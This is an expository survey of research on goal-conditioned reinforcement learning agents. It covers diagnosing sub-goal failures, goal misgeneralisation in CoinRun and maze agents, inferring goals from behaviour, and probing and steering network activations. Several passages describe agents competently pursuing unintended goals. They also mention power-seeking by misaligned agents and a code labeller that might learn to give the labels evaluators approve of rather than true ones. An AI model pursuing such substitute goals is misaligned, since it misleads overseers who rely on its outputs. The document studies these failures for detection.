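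Suppose the agent in the two rooms has to go from (−4,2) to (2,3) through (−2,1), the doorway and (1,1). That makes four sub-goals, counting the final goal. If the agent reaches each one 90% of the time, it should complete the trip about 66% of the time, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If it succeeds only 30% of the time when it chooses its own sub-goals, the problem is probably how it chooses them.

This inference holds only if the reach rates stay the same in sequence. A walking robot may arrive at one sub-goal off balance and be less likely to reach the next. If its rate in sequence were 74%, it would complete the trip only 30% of the time even with perfect sub-goals, since 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30. The second step helps distinguish the two explanations. A result near 66% suggests that sub-goal selection is at fault, one near 30% suggests that the low-level policy is, and one in between suggests that both are.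 The second step also accounts for trips in which the agent misses a sub-goal but recovers, which the multiplication ignores.

In the third step, it is better to count the extra steps that the chosen sub-goal adds to the route than to require an exact match, because several sub-goals can be equally good.

Ahn and colleagues diagnosed HIQL in this way on eight mazes. On many of them, it succeeded in under 20% of attempts. When they kept the low-level policy unchanged and supplied the next section of the shortest route as the sub-goal, success rose to around 90%. These sub-goals were always close by, so the test doesn't show that the low-level policy could reach every reasonable sub-goal.

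They then examined the values behind the agent's choices, which should rise along a good route. HIQL's values did so near the goal but often fell when the goal was far off, so training could favour sub-goals that led backwards. In one version of the giant humanoid maze, the later of two states had the higher value only 71% of the time. Updating over 20 steps at a time raised this to 94%, and success rose from 28% to 79%. In a giant ant maze, however, the same measure improved only from 91% to 94% while success rose from 2% to 37%, so it doesn't capture everything that went wrong. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method is still limited by using the same number of steps per update for near and distant goals.

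Selection can also fail because a search exploits errors in a model. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a high-level planner to an agent that uses a learned model to push a T-shaped block into position. When the goal was 50 steps away, the agent succeeded in 52.7% of attempts without the high-level planner and only 38.7% with it. Given correct sub-goals from recordings, the same low-level planner succeeded in 73.3%.

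The high-level search had found sequences of sub-goals that were predicted to end very close to the goal but started with a poor target. Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to sequences resembling those in the training data, which raised success to 48.7%. Success reached 64.0% when the agent also planned all its sub-goals at the start and kept to them. For goals 75 steps away, keeping to the plan did worse than replanning, at 22.0% against 32.7%. These figures are for the best settings the researchers found for each method, so an engineer who can't run the same search for settings may see smaller gains.

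A tester who supplies sub-goals by hand also decides when to move on to the next one, which can hide a third kind of failure. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, high-level controllers that didn't check the robot's progress left an average of between 32.6% and 43.4% of sub-goals too early and never returned to them. With a reliable check, the low-level policy became the main limit. The robot kept retrying objects it couldn't handle and often ran out of time before it reached the later sub-goals.

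## Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

A tester who supplies correct sub-goals by hand has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. This is usually easy if the agent takes its goal as an input. It is harder if the agent learned from a reward alone, because the reward is part of the training program and the agent keeps only the behaviour that the reward produced. In a new situation, that behaviour may lead to an outcome the engineers never intended. An observer can try to predict the outcome by studying the agent's training or watching what the agent does.

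### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

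Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies without reaching any goal.

The reward was correctly specified, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward does not favor either goal. The same thing could happen in the two rooms. Suppose the agent earns its reward for reaching a lamp that always stands at (5,3). An agent that looks for the lamp and an agent that walks to (5,3) whether or not the lamp is there would have identical records, and only moving the lamp would tell them apart.

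A few training levels that separate the goals can be enough to change which one the agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. In a repeat of the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level found them anywhere.

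Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can leave the wrong goal undetected. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average (0.02 when α is 2%). If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun, an α of 2% was enough to make it much less likely.

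Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that ignores the coin does worst where the coin is out of its way, so the program keeps presenting such levels until the agent learns to go for the coin. The researchers proved that a policy within ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of the best possible return on any new mix of the same levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. The approach also needs a reward that remains correct on unusual levels.

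### Reading the agent's goal from a test

Identifying the agent's goal takes care even after such a test, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than to any pursuit of the coin.

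An agent's behavior in a single test can fit several wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether their agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" was the better description.

The value function's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. These estimates had guided the policy's training, but anyone who used them to predict the agent's behaviour would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

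### Which of the fitting goals an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn, either because they involve simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. In one of their experiments, a sub-goal became such a substitute. The agent moved through a maze with keys and chests, earning a reward for each chest it opened and using up a key each time. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the on-screen inventory.

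*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, proposes that training tends to produce the simplest goal that succeeds in training. It argues that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. The post applies this rule to an agent that collects apples and needs shields against monsters. The agent keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone, as if its goal were the simpler "shields and apples" rather than "shields while there are monsters, and apples". The post does not test the rule experimentally, and a commenter suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

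It is also hard to say in advance which goal is simpler. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour. But "yellow" is not obviously a simpler goal than "line".

### Scoring an agent's preferences

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied the question with many more agents. Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid containing an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent sees the maze as an image. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Episodes last at most 200 steps.

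Twelve agents each trained on one object for 3 million steps. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. The main analysis covers all 108 agents.

In the test, each maze held two objects. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 possible objects, which made 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither. These agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so their choices might have followed no pattern.

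To look for one, Brown and Young gave each object a score v for each agent. The rule for a choice between objects A and B is

$$\Pr(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

Suppose an agent scores a red cross 1.1 higher than a red ring, and the red ring 0.8 higher than a black ring. It picks the red cross over the red ring with probability 0.75, and the red ring over the black ring with probability 0.69. The red cross scores 1.9 higher than the black ring, so an observer who has never seen the agent choose between those two can predict that it will pick the cross with probability 0.87. The prediction would fail for an agent with circular preferences, such as one that also preferred the black ring to the red cross, because no set of scores can represent them.

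The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. On average, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The average also includes 190 further agents, most of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, and 24 scores summarise most of the information in the 276 pairings.

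The scores describe an average over random mazes. They don't account for which object is nearer, so they can't predict a choice in a particular maze as accurately as they predict the overall percentages.

### How training shaped the preferences

The 89.73% figure comes from observing some of an agent's choices and predicting others. Brown and Young also wanted to predict choices from training alone and began by looking for patterns in the scores.

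Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all. Brown and Young point out that networks of the type they used are known to favour shape. Langosco and colleagues' agent also processed images but favoured colour, so a general rule about shape and colour seems unlikely.

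Goals learned early in training persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for either.

When the two goals shared a feature, the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably. If an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses stayed much weaker than in an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

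### A model with ten variables

To predict such effects, the researchers replaced the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten variables, the same as the number of colours and shapes. The value of an object is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape, and w holds the ten variables. The matrix S is the same for all agents. It sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. If the agent trains on a goal g until the variables settle, they move to

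$$w'=w+\frac{1/\tau-v_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

This changes the variables by the smallest amount that brings the goal's value to 1/τ. The constant τ reflects how reliably the agents pursue their training goals. The fitted τ was about 0.7, so 1/τ is about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% chance of reaching the goal in an episode.

In a simplified version, all features start at 0, gain value equally fast, and don't affect one another. Training on a red cross has to raise its value to 1.4, so red and cross each gain 0.7. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, that object already has a value of 0.7 because it is red. To supply the remaining 0.7, red and diamond each gain 0.35.

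| Feature | Red cross only | Red cross, then red diamond | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The simplified model reproduces the main patterns. Cross keeps its value during the second stage, red gains value, and diamond ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. An agent with the first history picks a blue cross over a blue diamond 59% of the time, and an agent with the second history does so 41% of the time. If the two goals share no feature, each feature ends up with a value of 0.7 regardless of training order.

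In the full model, the fitted feature strengths were 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. This fits the two agents above, since cross outweighs red but red outweighs diamond.

### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices, including how often the agent reached neither object. A perfect prediction scores 0. The table compares their model with simpler versions. The first column of results shows how each version scored on training histories they had held back. The second shows how each version scored when they fitted it to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

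| Version | Held-back histories | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Features do not affect each other | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's last training goal is not enough to predict its preferences. Brown and Young acknowledge that the order of training goals improves predictions surprisingly little on average. Order matters only for goals that share a feature, and they suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture the effect.

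The full model could be improved, since it leaves a mismatch of 0.151, while scores fitted directly to each agent's choices leave 0.092 on the same data. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, but in 79.0% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. Some of its success therefore comes from predicting when an agent will pursue anything at all.

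These results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That suits coloured shapes, but it would not suit a goal such as "bring the key to the chest", where neither the key nor the chest is useful without the other. The experiment also included no sub-goals, so its results can't be used to predict when an agent will start to pursue one for its own sake, as the key collector did.

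### Inferring a goal from an agent's moves

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's training can still learn from its moves. The usual method, as described in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{action})\propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

For each goal, the observer estimates how likely the action would be and multiplies this by how likely the goal was to begin with. The method is called inverse planning because it infers a goal from actions, the reverse of planning actions to reach a goal.

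Suppose the agent in the two rooms is at (−2,0) and has one of three equally likely goals, two in the right room and one in the left. It doesn't always make the best move. It steps right, towards the doorway, with probability 0.9 if its goal is in the right room and 0.1 if its goal is in the left room. The observer sees it step right.

| Goal | Probability before | Chance of this step | Probability after |
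|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| (2,−3) | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| (−5,−3) | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |

The observer can now be 95% sure that the goal is in the right room, but each of the two goals there is still less than 50% likely. If the agent takes another step right, with the same probabilities, the chance that the goal is in that room rises to 99.4%, while each of the two goals stays just under 50%. The observer can't tell the two apart from the agent's moves until the agent is through the doorway and turns up or down.

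The calculation depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent walks into the corner at (−1,3) and comes back out. If the observer assumes that the agent always takes a shortest route, the detour rules out (2,3) as its goal. But an agent that didn't account for the wall might well enter the corner on its way to (2,3). *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models an agent that plans only a limited distance ahead and plans again as it goes. The paper's program updates the probability of each goal after each action, and inferred goals accurately even when the agent backtracked or failed.

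Some behaviour has no goal behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared how well an agent's path on a grid was explained by heading for some cell or by following an arbitrary rule for each cell. The goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that kept going to the place where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere. The comparison can thus distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but the researchers note that it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

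### Sub-goals that many goals share

The two-room example shows that a bottleneck, a sub-goal shared by many goals, is easier to predict than the final goal. Suppose the agent starts at (−4,2) and its goal is equally likely to be any of the other 70 cells. An observer who guesses the goal has a 1.4% chance of being right, compared with a 51% chance for one who guesses that the agent will go to the doorway, since 36 of the 70 possible goals are in the doorway or beyond it.

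For the same reason, reaching a shared sub-goal reveals little about the goal it serves. An agent that walks to the doorway could be pursuing any goal in the right room, and one that collects keys could go on to open any chest. Langosco and colleagues cite arguments that capable systems with a wrong goal may seek power as a means to that goal. If so, an observer might predict the power-seeking without knowing the goal, and might learn little about the goal from seeing it.

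An observer may also want to know whether the agent is treating a place as a sub-goal. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) extended inverse planning to sequences of sub-goals. In its experiment, 29 people saw the paths of warehouse workers on their way to a delivery point, eight paths for each of 22 jobs, and judged which items the workers had to collect. A detour to an item is strong evidence that it was a sub-goal. An item on the shortest path provides no such direct evidence, because the worker might have passed it anyway.

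Repetition can provide evidence of an agent's goal even when each path alone does not. In one job, every path was an efficient route to the destination, but people worked out which items were required because the workers passed them too often for coincidence. A model that considered the paths together identified the same items. Across all the jobs, its answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.64 for a version that considered each path separately.

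The same reasoning applies to the two rooms. Visiting (−5,−3) on the way from (−4,2) to (2,3) takes the agent 19 steps instead of 11, so a single such trip is strong evidence that it meant to go there. The cell (−2,1) lies on 24 of the 40 shortest routes. An agent that picked at random among the 40 would pass through the cell on eight trips in a row only about 1.7% of the time, so eight such trips would suggest a sub-goal. Repeated trips through the doorway wouldn't suggest one, because every route has to cross it.

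Changing the environment is more informative, as it was in the maze experiments with rats. An agent that wants keys only to open chests should stop collecting them once it has enough, but Langosco and colleagues' agent kept collecting them. In the two rooms, an observer could open a second doorway on a shorter route and see whether the agent still uses the old one. If it does, the observer still has to check that the agent has noticed the new doorway.

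### What choices between goals reveal

An agent's behaviour depends on both its goal and what it expects its actions to do. An observer who knows how the agent expects the world to work can therefore use inverse planning to infer its goal. Conversely, an observer who can set the agent's goals can infer from its choices what it has learned about the world, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models*.

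The method uses composite goals, which are sequences of sub-goals joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot may have to either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is good at such tasks, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. By varying the options and recording the robot's choices, an observer can estimate these probabilities numerically.

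Suppose the floor at (−1,0) is slippery, so a step right reaches the doorway with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails. The agent must try this step ten times, returning to (−1,0) after each try. It can meet its goal in either of two ways, by having at most r tries succeed or by having more than r succeed, and its first action commits it to one of them.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
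|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most 9 |

A perfect agent switches from the second option to the first at r = 8. An observer who sees the switch can conclude, without watching a step, that a step succeeds with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. More tries would narrow the range.

Richens and colleagues' theorem extends this to imperfect agents, under the following conditions:

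- The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every composite goal with sequences of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate whose error is at most

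$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the slippery step, with δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 0.19 when n = 10 and 0.06 when n = 101. An agent that handles longer sequences must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model. The proof uses only n simple composite goals, although the theorem assumes competence at the full set of composite goals.

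The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. To make the best immediate choice, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. The researchers proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

The method was tested on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and their choices gave more accurate estimates. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third condition, but the average error still fell as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem predicts.

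That condition is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if an agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, and it is less than perfect, it will break any fixed limit on failure once the goals are long enough. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent fails by no more than δ on those goals, with δ below 0.5, the error is at most

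$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left[\frac{1}{2(n+1)}+\delta P(1-P)\right]$$

For the slippery step with n = 10 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.06, which the earlier bound reaches only with sequences about ten times as long. An agent can thus have an accurate model of the doorway and a poor one of some distant corner. But Lu and colleagues' procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability, which it takes as an input. It can certify that an agent understands a step, but it is less useful when engineers haven't already measured that step.

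If an agent accepts goals as input, an observer could in principle combine the two kinds of inference, first giving the agent known goals to learn what it expects, then using those expectations to work out which sub-goals it is pursuing. But Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer therefore can't assume that the agent works out its route from the model and picks the doorway as a step along it.

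### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who doesn't control the agent's goals may be unable to separate what it wants from what it expects. If the agent in the two rooms walks to (−1,3) and stays there, it may want to be in the corner, or it may want to reach (2,3) and expect to get through the wall. Both explanations fit every step, but they predict different behavior if someone opens a gap in the wall at (0,3).

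Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system has learned exactly how well each one works for patients with high and low blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held at one level by a second drug. The paper describes two models of the disease that both fit everything the system has seen. Under the first, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. Nobody can tell from the system's past behaviour which model it has learned, and therefore which treatment it will choose.

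An observer can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out a choice. For agents that pick whatever their model rates best, Bellot and colleagues derived a formula for when this is possible. Ruling out choices is easier if the new conditions were common in training, and observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

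These results assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that training may have produced a goal that matches the intended one only in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by showing that some looser limits on the system's behaviour still hold if its actual goal was closely tied to the observed one during training. No limits hold if there is no known connection between the two goals.

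Goal misgeneralisation is hardest to detect when the people testing an agent can't judge the result. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a system that learns from human evaluators' feedback to label computer code as correct or faulty. Its goal could be to give the true label or the label an evaluator would approve. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both goals earn the same reward, as with the coin and the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues could tell those two goals apart by moving the coin. The equivalent test here is code with a fault too subtle for the evaluators to find, but they would need to know about the fault to tell which label was true.

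## Looking for goals and sub-goals inside a trained network

When an agent's behaviour fits several goals, researchers may be able to tell from its network which one it is pursuing. To choose an action, the network turns each observation into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for signs of where the agent is heading, usually with linear probes. They can also change the activations and watch what the agent does.

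### What counts as evidence

Suppose researchers want to know whether the agent in the two rooms represents going through the doorway. They record its activations at the start of many attempts and train a linear probe on them to predict whether the agent will cross to the other room. If every attempt starts in the left room, whether the agent crosses depends only on whether the goal is on the right, and the goal is part of the network's input. A probe trained on the raw input would do just as well, so a high score would not be evidence that the network had computed anything beyond its input.

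Now suppose attempts can start in either room, so the agent has to cross whenever its start and goal are in different rooms. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of the raw coordinates separates crossings in both directions from trips within a room. If a linear probe can predict from the network's activations whether the agent has to cross, the network itself must have combined start and goal.

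That still wouldn't show that the network uses the answer. The main evidence of use comes from interventions, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes. In the two rooms, researchers could alter the activations so that the probe's answer changes from "cross" to "stay". If an agent bound for (2,3) then stays on the left, the information affects its behavior. They would also need to try random alterations of the same size, because a large enough disturbance can make any agent go off course.

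Kobayashi and colleagues could both decode and steer their sequence model's sub-goals, but information that can be decoded from a network often has little effect on its behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a second network to break a language model's activations down into simpler features. It then ranked the features by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's choice.

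*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found similarly mixed evidence in a language model that navigated grids. A non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of cells, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two cells on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the map decoded by the probe, so many errors may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. However, replacing activations at a single layer, in the positions where the probes worked, did not change the model's choices, which changed only when the intervention covered every layer at once. The model may therefore be acting on a different copy of the map from the one the probe decodes.

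### A maze network with two targets

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the coin-collecting agent, also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these networks in detail. During its training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner, which is another case of goal misgeneralisation.

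To find out what decides between the two, Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner part at some square. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time when it used three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner in a straight line,
- from the parting of the routes to the cheese in steps,
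- from the parting of the routes to the cheese in a straight line.

The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short, so its choice of target depends on the maze and is not just random.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is the unexpected factor, because only the number of steps matters to an agent that has to walk there. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby helps make the agent pursue it. The evidence for this is weak. Without that distance, the model was still right 81.7% of the time, and in several of the other networks the distance had no effect or a slight effect in the opposite direction.

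The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, they saw high activations at the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels guide the agent, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and checked the agent's most likely action where the routes split. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

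A further test compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random. The table shows how much the agent's action probabilities changed, on average, across every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | From a maze with the cheese in the same place | From any other maze |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels, as expected. But replacing their activations with ones from a maze with the cheese in the same place still had 70% as much effect as using activations from any other maze, so the channels must carry other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked the cheese.

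### Moving the target by hand

The most striking experiment changed a single activation out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set one point in one cheese channel to a high value, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct move on the way to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean:

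$$P=\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t}$$

Here t is the number of steps. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Even with a probability of 0.695 for every move, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

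It is also unclear whether such an edit changes the agent's goal or only what it perceives. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted it, the agent was much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector did not make the agent keener on cheese. This suggests that the channels record where the cheese is, while whatever makes the agent walk towards it lies elsewhere in the network. Similarly, changing the goal input of the agent in the two rooms from (2,3) to (−5,−3) would turn it around without showing why it heads for whatever its input specifies.

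The agent's attraction to the corner is harder to explain. The researchers built a similar vector by comparing a maze with a version whose open squares reached further into the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. An engineer would want to remove this unintended goal, but the researchers could only strengthen it.

### Probing for plans in Sokoban

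Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

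The researchers guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For each fact, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers aren't known until the episode is over, so a probe that gets them right early is predicting what the agent will do.

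Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could be accurate without predicting any moves. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and rarely gives that answer wrongly. The table gives the average F1 score (1 is perfect) over the five answers, for probes on the network's second layer and for probes on the raw board.

| What the probe predicts | What it receives | Network | Raw board |
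|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| The agent's steps | A 3 by 3 block | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Pushes of boxes | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Pushes of boxes | A 3 by 3 block | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison slightly favors the network, because the raw-board probe receives only the contents of that square, while the network has been able to combine information from the whole board. Using a larger block of squares improves the raw-board probe a great deal and the network's probe hardly at all. The network therefore seems to store its prediction for each square at that square.

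Bush and colleagues also used this method to test whether the agent plans with a list of moves, such as "left, left, up", instead of a map of arrows. They trained probes on all the activations in a layer to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent doesn't appear to store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can decode.

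### How the plans form

When the researchers drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. During the agent's internal computation, some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In the two rooms, a network of this kind would extend one chain of arrows forwards from (−4,2) and another backwards from (2,3) until they joined.

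The agent also revised its plans. On one board, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. A few rounds of computation later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. Such examples are suggestive, but researchers who look through many boards can always find some that fit their interpretation.

A better test used levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it can never enter the corridor. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait before its first move to give it more time to compute. The agent could solve at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed to wait one step for 4 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. We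 would expect this if the plan has to spread back from the far end before the agent can detect the problem.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. A probe has a list of 32 weights w for each answer, and adding this list to the activations g of a square should make the network represent that answer there:

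$$g\leftarrow g+w$$

The intervention added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so throwing the agent off course wasn't enough. The table shows the success rate over 200 levels of each type, using weights from trained probes and random weights of similar size.

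| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set of weights to the next, so the trained figures would mean little without the random ones for comparison. The gap between the two is still large everywhere except for the box's route at the first layer.

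Edits could also improve the agent's play. On 200 levels with blocked-corridor traps, the agent always failed if it had to move immediately. When Bush and colleagues wrote the missing part of the plan into its activations, it solved levels without the wait it would otherwise have needed. A random disturbance would be unlikely to help in this way, so this is the strongest evidence that the arrows work as a plan.

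### Reading the plan without probes

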